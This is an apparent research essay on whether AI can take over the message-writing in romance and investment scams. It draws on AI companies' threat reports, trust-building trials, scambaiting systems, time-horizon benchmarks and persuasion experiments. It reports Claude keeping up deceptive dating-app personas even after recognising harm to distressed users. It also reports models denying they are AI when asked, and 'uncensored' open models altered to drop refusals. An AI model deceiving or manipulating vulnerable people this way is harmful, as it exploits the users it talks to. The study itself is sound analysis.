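The three-to-one ratio counts profiles in a feed, not the work done by AI and people. Suppose a worker opened the app for one hour a day while three AI personas were available for all 24. The worker would provide one of every 73 hours of availability, despite being one of the four profiles. AI could therefore have sent far more than 75% of the messages. But it could have brought in a smaller share of the income, since one live call with a worker might persuade a doubtful user to keep buying coins for a month. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages or how much income came from each group.

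It also doesn't give the number of suspicious users, though the studio tracked them. That figure would be one of the most useful in the case because it would show how often people realized they weren't talking to a person. Without it, the scale of the operation mainly shows that the studio expected coin sales to cover the cost of the messages, not that users trusted the personas as much as they would have trusted a person.

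### Which way the reports lean

AI companies see only the traffic to their own models, which distorts their reports in two opposite ways. The reports leave out gangs that don't use AI, so a reader who took the cases as a representative sample would overestimate how much fraud involves AI. But a report can also understate how much a particular gang uses AI. If a gang wrote its messages with another company's model and used ChatGPT only to translate them, OpenAI would see only the translation and might reasonably assume that a person had written the originals. OpenAI warns that groups may use different models at different points in their work.

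Anthropic could describe the other companies' models in GTG-15001, presumably because the studio had also used Claude to build its apps, which exposed their design. Few investigators see this much. Outside sources can't easily fill the gaps, because accounts of AI crime rarely name the model involved, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026).

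The choice of cases tends to overstate how automated fraud is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The same report includes a hacking operation in which AI agents did nearly all the work. A network of 4,700 artificial lovers is more newsworthy than another room of typists translating their messages. The sample is also small. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers, while Southeast Asia alone has hundreds of suspected scam sites.

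Despite this kind of selection, one well-documented case, even an unusual one, is enough to prove that AI can keep thousands of paid chats going, though it can't show how common the practice is.

A company might also choose cases that make it look good, though Anthropic included some that don't. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges it sampled from GTG-15001. In a few of these, Claude continued even though its reasoning had identified the harm, including in conversations with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress.

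Claims about money and victims are probably too high. In the Date Bait case, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, or the losses that users in Poipet mentioned. A worker who faces punishment for a poor day has a reason to exaggerate when reporting to the boss. The evidence about who did what is more trustworthy, because users mostly revealed it incidentally while getting help with their work. Someone who asks for a translation of a supervisor's order has no reason to exaggerate. The message count for GTG-15001 appears to come from Anthropic's own records, which would make it more reliable still.

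Careless criminals are easier to catch, and an operation that automates everything and disguises it well may never appear in a company's report, so fraud probably looks less automated than it is. One Date Bait user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". The instructions behind GTG-15001, by contrast, read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Companies sometimes need outside help to find even the less subtle cases. An independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on Poipet.

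The reports also lag behind the technology. GTG-15001 came out five months after the activity it describes, and the studio hadn't been using Anthropic's strongest models. What Claude did on those apps in April is therefore a low estimate of what AI could do there by the end of the year.

AI companies' largest blind spot is models that criminals run on their own computers, where the companies can't monitor them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "uncensored" models, which are freely available models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. They found criminals using these models to run malicious services and exchanging advice in underground forums on how to build cheap ones.

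Open models may suit romance scams particularly well. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, had AI agents attempt romance scams in a simulated online environment. The leading models' safeguards held, and very small models weren't capable enough, but medium-sized open models complied and were capable of running the scams. If gangs have found the same, the most automated scams are running on models that OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe, and the companies' reports understate how far automation has gone.

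The strong safeguards in that experiment seem to conflict with Claude's behaviour on the dating apps. The difference may be that a scammer eventually has to ask for money, which a model can detect, whereas the apps charged their users outside the conversation. If so, AI companies would see plenty of a scam's friendly chat but fewer of its requests for money, because gangs would have to give that part to a person or to a model of their own.

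Investigators who study fraud from outside the AI companies provide a check on these findings. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found little use of generative AI when it reported on romance scams in 2025. Since then, according to its *Fauxmantic Overtures*, scammers have increasingly used AI-generated text and pictures to build detailed fake personas, where they once stole photographs or posed as celebrities. This matches the trend in the AI companies' reports and doesn't depend on access to anyone's model. But outside investigators mostly see profiles, websites and advertisements, and seldom see the private conversations in which a scammer wins a victim's trust.

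## Can AI build trust over days or weeks as well as a person?

Some researchers have staged trust-building conversations themselves, which lets them read every message. Gressel and colleagues made the most direct comparison between AI and people. In early 2025, they had volunteers text with two strangers for a week without telling the volunteers that one stranger was an AI agent.

### A week with two strangers

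The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main trial, but 10 of those withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. Each agreed to chat with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text and no links.

The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their normal work and had six hours of training in tactics from real scam playbooks. They and the agent had similar invented personas and followed a seven-day plan that moved from small talk to more personal subjects. All the conversations were platonic.

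The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used GPT-4o for summaries. It worked from a summary of each earlier day, paced its replies as a busy person would, and wrote first if the chat had been silent for too long. Nobody approved its messages, though the researchers checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

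Afterwards the volunteers rated statements about each partner from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from published questionnaires and covered whether the partner seemed reliable, whether the volunteer could confide in them, how much the volunteer trusted them online, and how connected the volunteer felt. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall trust score.

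The agent's average trust score was 3.78 and the human partners' was 3.31, according to Greenberg. The p-value was 0.007, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials if people trusted both kinds of partner equally. The agent's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p=0.004) and connection (p=0.020). It also scored higher for reliability (p=0.076) and online trust (p=0.085), but chance could more easily explain those gaps.

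They were also more willing to do what the agent asked. It persuaded 46% of them to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%.

### How much can 22 people show?

The trust result is fairly solid for such a small trial because each volunteer rated both partners. Someone who trusts everybody would raise both scores, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The size of the gap is much less certain. Working back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale for the true difference.

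The installation result is less certain. The 46% and 18% represent 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. If the 10 and the 4 had come from two separate groups of 22, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, would give a two-sided p of about 0.10, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

But the same people received both requests, so a paired test is more suitable. McNemar's test ignores anyone who gave both partners the same answer and counts only those who installed one app but not the other. If the partner made no difference, each of those people would be equally likely to have favoured the human or the AI, as in a coin toss. The result therefore depends on how many volunteers installed both apps, which the two percentages don't reveal. There are five possibilities:

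| Installed both apps | Installed only the AI's | Installed only the human's | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Only the first row, where nobody installed the app for the human alone, has a p-value below 0.05. That case is quite possible, since anyone willing to install an app for the less persuasive partner might well do it for the other too. But a single volunteer who installed it only for the human would push p above 0.05. The installations are therefore decent evidence that the agent wasn't much worse than trained staff, but weak evidence that it was better.

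Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out, which is another reason for caution. The researchers attributed this to lack of time or interest, not distress. But a volunteer who loses interest resembles a victim who stops replying, and the results exclude these volunteers. Since everyone had both partners, it's hard to know which one, if either, made them lose interest.

### Would it have worked on Martin?

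Martin could have stopped answering Elena whenever he liked, whereas the volunteers had agreed to chat every day. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had a university's assurance that these strangers were safe. Gressel and colleagues accept that the trial can't show how well an agent would hold people's interest in the first exchanges, when they might easily stop replying, though they note that volunteers often chatted for longer than required. These conditions weaken the absolute figures more than the comparison between the agent and the human partners, because the university's backing should have helped both equally.

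A week is also short for a scam that can take months. The researchers reply that low-level workers often need only enough trust to hand the victim to someone senior. Koorimannil's managers gave him just four days, which supports the researchers' point. But for a gang that works as Elena's does, a week covers only the beginning, when there is little to remember. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time. It blamed its own forgetfulness, and volunteers readily accepted the excuse. Over seven weeks, such lapses might make Martin suspicious, or he might find them no stranger than anyone else's.

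The human side may be the weakest part of the comparison. The staff lacked the months of practice a real scammer has, and nobody was threatening to beat them if they failed. The researchers concede that a real syndicate would probably do better. They described the human to Greenberg as an expert in romance scams, which seems inconsistent with six hours of training. But many compound workers are also newcomers following a script, and someone handling dozens of victims at once can't give any of them much attention.

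Attention may explain much of the result. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of all their messages to the agent, and one called its company "almost addictive". The agent was nearly always free to answer and revived conversations that had lapsed, so people may have trusted it more because it was there more. The reason wouldn't matter to a gang, but the agent's advantage would then be its constant availability and persistence rather than an unusual skill at reading people.

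The partners also made different requests. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the agent asked for help trying out a productivity app that its persona had supposedly worked on. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious. That is reasonable, but they could have swapped the apps for half the volunteers. Some of the ten who installed the agent's app may have done so as a favour to a friend, whereas the human didn't ask for a favour.

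Nobody risked any money, either. Gressel and colleagues treat the installations as a measure of trust and not as a prediction of financial losses.

The ban on photographs and calls removed the ways a wary victim might check on Elena. This makes the trial unrealistic as a simulation of a whole scam, but it helps test the ability explanation because it separates the typist's job from the need to prove that a real person is there.

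According to Greenberg, only one volunteer realized without being told that a partner was an AI. Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which also makes a scam look obvious to victims once they know about it. Perhaps the volunteers had noticed something odd but had no reason to think of AI. If so, the AI went undetected partly because nobody had raised the possibility, and it might not fool a victim who had read about AI scams.

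Both of the agent's models were well behind those of late 2026, so AI would probably be better at the conversation itself if the trial were repeated. It might also be less willing to take part. When the researchers tested newer models in mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted to being AI if told that the deception was unethical. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it, and even Claude kept pretending to be human when simply asked whether it was a bot.

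### Scammers who talked to a machine for weeks

Other researchers have had AI play the victim, usually to learn which bank accounts and websites scammers use. These studies last longer than a week, and the AI has to fool professional scammers who can leave at any time.

In the summer of 2025, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues ran a system called Chatterbox for seven weeks (*Victim as a Service*, 2025). They gave 37 invented victims social media accounts and waited for strangers to approach. Of the 4,725 scammer accounts that approached them, Chatterbox talked to 568. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days. The longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days, nearly the whole study.

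In most conversations, the scammers asked questions to test whether the target was genuine, and in a fifth of them they asked for a selfie. The system could supply an artificial one, and the scammers often continued the conversation.

But Chatterbox had human help. Staff approved its first ten exchanges with each scammer and reviewed the conversation again after every ten further messages from the scammer. They could rewrite a reply, and had to confirm every selfie and every move to another app. The 46-day conversation is therefore evidence only about AI under light supervision.

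Playing a victim is also easier than playing a scammer. Elena has to keep Martin interested, while a scammer who hopes to be paid will put up with a dull victim. Chatterbox never tried to revive a conversation, and the scammers sent two messages for each one it sent.

The researchers first tried OpenAI and Llama models, which refused parts of the role and wrote at unnatural length. Some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI, and staff had to pick the best of several drafts. Newer open models, DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, followed instructions better and sounded more natural. For this job at least, the ability explanation was partly right about the older models but less so about the newer ones.

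*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) roughly compares AI alone with AI plus a human editor. It analyses five months of email from a system that wrote to 2,638 known scam addresses. Operators sent the AI's messages unchanged for 120 days, then could edit them before sending for the next 34 days.

Just over half of the scammers never answered, partly because many of the addresses had already stopped working. Conversations with the rest lasted 10.6 days on average, but half ended within 4.4 days. The longest lasted 139 days but had only 20 messages, too few to count as much of a relationship.

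The scammer gave away payment details in 31% of answered conversations when the AI wrote alone and in 34% when people could edit. With this many conversations, chance could easily produce that difference. Editing seemed to get results sooner, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but the phase with editing was shorter, which left no time for slow successes that would have raised its average. Operators left 69% of the AI's suggestions unchanged, so they evidently thought most were good enough.

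The results from these systems don't show how many scammers realized they were talking to an AI and left without saying so. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points out that scammers can use cues in a conversation to screen out targets who won't pay. In *Anansi* (2026), a similar system for job scams, people stepped in whenever the AI's replies began to look artificial. Scammers may have used AI too. One sent Chatterbox what looked like a request to a language model to improve a sentence, apparently pasted into the wrong window.

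### When people know it is a chatbot

Gressel and colleagues kept their trial to seven days partly because they were deceiving people who might become attached. In longer experiments, researchers avoid this problem by telling participants that they are talking to a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They altered the workings of a Llama model to make it friendlier for some people and more distant for others. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, yet they became sadder about conversations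 ending. If the same happened with Elena, Martin might enjoy her company less after a month and still find her harder to give up.

The researchers also let some versions of the model draw on earlier conversations. People noticed, but it had little effect on how much they liked the AI. That is surprising if a long relationship depends on remembering details such as a daughter's exams. But people may be more forgiving when a chatbot forgets such things than when a girlfriend does.

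The best evidence against AI is a study of 296 first-year students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. For two weeks, each student texted another student, texted a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that it expressed more empathy than the human partners. A third of the human pairs swapped contact details at the end. However, the pairs had met briefly in person at the start, which gave them an advantage over the chatbot.

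Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days on either the companion app Replika or word games. Here too, the app made no overall difference to their social health, but people who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human. Scammers look for such people, so an average across ordinary volunteers may understate how attached a chosen victim would become.

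These results seem to conflict with the seven-day trial, in which people preferred the AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difference may depend on whether people believe they are talking to an AI. In the experiment, 492 German students spent 15 minutes trading answers to personal questions with a partner. Either real students or PaLM 2, an old Google model, had written the partner's answers in advance. On emotional subjects, students who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to a real person. Students who believed they were talking to an AI wrote less and felt less close.

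The researchers had predicted that humans would do better. They think the AI did better because it revealed more about "itself", which is easy for a writer that can invent a life and feels no embarrassment. Fifteen minutes is only long enough to start a friendship, but the result is a reason not to apply the disappointing studies of chatbots directly to scams. People in those studies knew they were talking to an AI, whereas a gang hides it.

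Some people use chatbots for much longer than any of these experiments lasted. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who responded, 331 were still using chatbots. That is at least 28% of the original group, and the true share could be far higher because most people didn't respond. These people had chosen to use a chatbot, though, and many may have wanted entertainment more than a partner.

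### What remains of the ability explanation

The view that fraud gangs keep typists because AI can't build trust by text now looks weak. An agent built on early-2025 models did at least about as well as trained staff over a week, and lightly supervised AI systems have kept some professional scammers talking for more than a month. Defending that view would require identifying a failure that these studies would miss.

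An AI agent might plausibly do worse than a person in two ways. It might lose too many victims, since they are free to leave and the volunteers were not, or it might contradict itself in the second month. The dating apps in GTG-15001 are some evidence against the first possibility, because their users could leave at any time and Claude still kept up conversations on a huge scale. The second remains open, because the seven-day trial was too short to test it and humans supervised Chatterbox's longest conversations.

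Gangs leave trust-building to newcomers, so an agent could be somewhat worse than an experienced scammer and still be useful. The agent also wouldn't have to plan the relationship, because gangs already have playbooks. The researchers likewise wrote the week's plan for their agent.

A gang that tried to automate its chats in 2023 may have been right to give up, because that year's models probably weren't good enough. If a gang still had people typing good-morning messages in 2026, the reason was more likely cost, habit or poor access to models.

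## Is a long relationship the same as a long task?

A job can last a long time without being hard to keep up, so Elena's seven weeks with Martin may not be the test they seem to be of whether AI can pursue one goal for a long time. Feeding a neighbour's cat every day for a year, for example, is no harder than opening a tin each day, and someone else could take over halfway through.

People may call a job "long-horizon" for any of five reasons. The job may take a lot of calendar time or involve many steps. Each step may depend heavily on earlier ones. A single mistake may do a lot of damage, or the worker may find out only much later whether a step was right.

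The table scores three jobs: a month of friendly chat like that of low-level scam workers, a software project that takes a skilled programmer several days, and running a whole fraud, from recruiting workers to laundering the money. The scores are rough and based on judgement rather than measurement.

| | A month of friendly chat | A multi-day software project | Running a whole fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
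| Calendar time | High: weeks | Low: days | Very high: months or years |
| Number of steps | Medium: hundreds of short messages | High: hundreds or thousands of edits, commands and tests | Very high: many people doing different jobs |
| Dependence on earlier steps | Low to medium: mostly the last few messages and a few pages of facts | High: new code has to work with the old code | High: the story, the trading site and the bank accounts must all fit together before anyone pays |
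| Cost of an error | Usually low: an apology often repairs it | Medium: tests catch many mistakes, but a bad early design can waste days | High: one traced payment can lead police to the rest |
| Delay of feedback | Short for each message, long for the final payment | Short for most bugs, long for design flaws | Long: a gang may learn months later that an account was unsafe |

### Why seven weeks of chat may be a short task

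The chat is long only in calendar time, which adds little difficulty for an AI agent because software can sit idle until the next message arrives, while a typist has to turn up every day for seven weeks. Koorimannil had less than ten minutes a shift for each person he chatted with. At ten minutes a day, seven weeks with Martin would take only about eight hours in total, or one ordinary working day.

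Those eight hours may not count as an eight-hour task by METR's standard, which excludes work that is easy to split up. Elena's messages depend partly on earlier ones, since she can't ask on Tuesday how the exam went unless Martin mentioned it on Monday. But several people can take turns being Elena. Gressel and colleagues describe trust-building as often the work of multiple operators. A senior colleague then takes over a victim they may never have spoken to. This works only if the notes and chat history contain most of what the newcomer needs. A programmer who inherits a half-debugged system usually has a harder time, because the code doesn't record everything the last person tried.

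The agent in the seven-day trial relied on similar notes: its daily summaries, the persona's backstory, the day's agenda and the last 20 messages. Seven weeks would produce about 50 summaries. At 200 words each, they would total 10,000 words, which current models can easily read in one go.

The agent may have forgotten a volunteer's name because summaries leave things out. An apology was enough to repair that lapse, but a program with a wrong variable name will fail even if the programmer apologizes.

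Over a long period, this forgiveness makes a large difference. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on a fraction *e* of days, and the victim forgives a fraction *r* of those mistakes. If each day is independent of the others, the chance that the relationship survives *n* days is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If Elena made a mistake on 5% of days and Martin forgave none of them, she would have only an 8% chance of still talking to him after 49 days. If he forgave nine mistakes out of ten, her chance would be 78%. To reach 78% without any forgiveness, she could make a mistake on only one day in 200. So an agent might do quite well at a long job where most mistakes are forgiven, even if it would be hopeless at a long job where none are.

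### What a week leaves out

The formula overstates the agent's chances because it assumes that Martin judges each mistake separately. He might accept the first excuse but become suspicious by the third.

Some mistakes are also harder to excuse than a forgotten name. Suppose Elena says in the second week that her father died when she was a student, and in the sixth that she is cooking him dinner. Martin can scroll up and check. As she invents more, she has more to contradict. Ten facts about her life form 45 pairs, while 200 facts form 19,900. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but the opportunities for contradiction still grow much faster than the conversation. Dependence on earlier steps could therefore be low in the first week and considerable by the seventh.

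Timing is difficult too. If Elena mentions investing too early, Martin may become wary, and if she waits too long, the gang wastes weeks on him. His reply to any one message won't show whether she has timed it well. An agent that always wrote the most pleasant reply might build a close friendship without ever bringing up investing.

AI may be weak at this sort of steering. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A payment from Martin is easy to recognise but may arrive two months after the message that made it possible.

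The seven-day trial tested little of this, because it was short and the agent followed a plan the researchers had written. But these objections apply more to an AI running the whole relationship alone than to one replacing a typist, who doesn't have to work out the timing either. Where managers allow only four days for each victim, contradictions have little time to build up. Staying consistent for two months is the more serious difficulty, because the typist does have to do that. A tired person with dozens of victims will also contradict themselves, though, and nobody has published a comparison of how often people and AIs do so.

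### Measuring the length of a task directly

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the best-known measure of how AI copes with longer tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives an AI agent six attempts at each one and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. If *b* were 1, its chance would be 80% when *t* was a quarter of *h*. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, and a gang would probably care more about the 80% horizon.

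The horizon has grown quickly. In January 2026, the longest METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, using a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

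The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and its estimates could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

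A task that takes people longer isn't always harder for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Beyond 30 minutes, it rose steadily with each doubling of task length. A reply to Martin takes a few minutes, so it would fall within or below that flat range if conversation behaved like software, but nobody has shown that it does.

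AI does worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly against taking the horizon literally, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, METR's method would give the same models horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found in practice and 41 times as long as Google found. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR figures from scores on other benchmarks and staff may have set the models some tasks that nobody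 could finish. But these errors would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap.

### Freelance projects that people were paid to do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a wider range of work. According to The Decoder, it uses 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

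When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record was 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, also checked whether AI did worse on projects that had taken people longer, and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with human hours. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The evidence is limited, since a model with a score of 8.3% has succeeded on only about 20 projects, and a modest trend would be hard to see in so few. But if length were the main obstacle, the longest projects should have had noticeably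 lower success rates.

GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that the kind of work matters more than its length. The model can finish software tasks that take a person a week, but in Anthropic's November table it scores only about 21% on the index, where half the projects took a professional less than 12 hours. Little can therefore be inferred from an AI's time horizon in software about how it would do in another field, and building trust is less like software than most work is. An agent in the index delivers files to a client who has already written down what they want, and doesn't have to keep that client interested for two months.

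### Did fraud staffing change when the scores did?

If gangs were waiting for AI that could handle longer tasks, they should have started replacing typists as these scores rose. The table compares the scores with the evidence on staffing. OpenAI's cases are listed by publication date, so the activity itself happened somewhat earlier.

| Date | Measures of long tasks | Evidence on staffing |
|---|---|---|
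| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about 50 minutes | Insiders describe people chatting with ChatGPT's help, and some automated greetings |
| October 2025 | Best score on the index is 2.5% | Networks that OpenAI banned use AI mostly for simple tasks such as translation |
| February to April 2026 | Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours; the index is at about 4% | One gang automates its "receptionist"; a dating-app studio has Claude play most of its personas |
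| July 2026 | The index reaches 15.8% | A gang in Poipet advertises for human chatters |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reaches about a working week; the index is at 41.3% | No account this recent |

The best score on the index rose sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, but there is no evidence of a comparable change in the compounds. A few operations automated more of their conversations, while at least one gang with access to ChatGPT was still looking for workers.

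If the number of typists had begun to fall as the scores rose, that would have supported the ability explanation, though not conclusively, because any two things that change steadily over the same two years will appear related. A sudden fall in staffing across compounds with very different labour costs after one model came out would be much stronger evidence.

The lag could mean that AI was already good enough at trust-building and that gangs kept people for other reasons. The seven-day trial supports this reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used for most of it, had a time horizon of under an hour, yet it kept up a relationship for a week and earned more trust than trained staff. The dating-app studio didn't need Anthropic's strongest models either. AI could evidently keep up a friendly conversation for days without being able to do a week of programming.

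Alternatively, building trust over months may require a level of consistency that AI hasn't reached, or reached only recently. In that case, staffing would barely change for years and then fall quickly once models reached that level. This is possible, but it doesn't easily explain why compounds that expect results in four days still use people.

Gangs may also have changed their staffing since the summer without anyone reporting it. Accounts from compounds lag by months, so the lack of a visible response to the index's latest jump is very weak evidence so far. If accounts of compounds in late 2026 still describe rooms full of typists, it will be much harder to argue that gangs were waiting for AI that could handle longer tasks.

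## Why do people still make the final push for money?

In accounts from the compounds, senior people still handle extraction even where AI helps with every earlier stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage is short but determines whether weeks of work bring in any money, so gangs keep it for their most skilled staff. When Martin hesitates over a large deposit, whoever is now playing Elena has to work out whether he is frightened, embarrassed or just busy, and find an answer before he rings his brother for advice. The same people run the fake trading site, invent its transactions and move the money. Insiders considered all this too critical to automate, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it even after AI has taken over the earlier stages.

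The final push for money supports the ability explanation better than trust-building does. Martin enjoys the morning messages, but he has good reason to resist sending his savings to a stranger. The conversation can go in directions that no playbook covers, and an apology may not repair a mistake.

The insiders' reasons, though, combine the claim that AI is worse at extraction than a senior scammer with the claim that gangs don't yet trust AI to do it. The second could be true even if AI would do it well. We can't tell from the interviews how far each claim is true, because few of the people interviewed had handled an extraction themselves. The rule also excludes nearly everyone in the compound from extraction. Even a fluent, charming typist has to hand Martin over, so the gangs aren't singling out AI.

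### Asking strangers for a pound

Research on persuasion is the best test of whether AI is worse than people at making the final push. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person.

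The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. This matters because a gang needs only a few outstanding persuaders, and an average could hide them. The researchers accept that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better.

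AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. An AI playing Elena would face the same limits, since Martin would find it odd if she answered every message instantly with 300 words. Even so, a gang would presumably be happy with a closer as persuasive as a champion debater.

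In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead over the canvassers is much more certain, at between 11 and 18 pence.

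Donors also gave the AI higher ratings for "commitment escalation", which means drawing someone from a small commitment into a larger one. Martin's small first deposit serves the same purpose. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from giving away one's savings. The researchers had only just promised people the money, the charity was famous, and donors weren't risking anything they would miss. Martin has to find large sums, perhaps explain them to his bank, and pay again the following week. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what people gave. A gang can keep talking to Martin between payments, so it may not need the effect to last that long.

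The canvassers were probably at a disadvantage too. They usually work face to face, but here they had to type, without copying and pasting. A senior scammer works by text every day and can paste in whatever has worked before. So the experiment makes it hard to argue that AI is bad at asking for money, but it doesn't show how AI would handle a man who is afraid of losing everything.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

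A second experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), looked at persuasion over a longer period. The researchers built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

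The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. These results come from the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, about half of whom also served as the comparison group for the open conversation.

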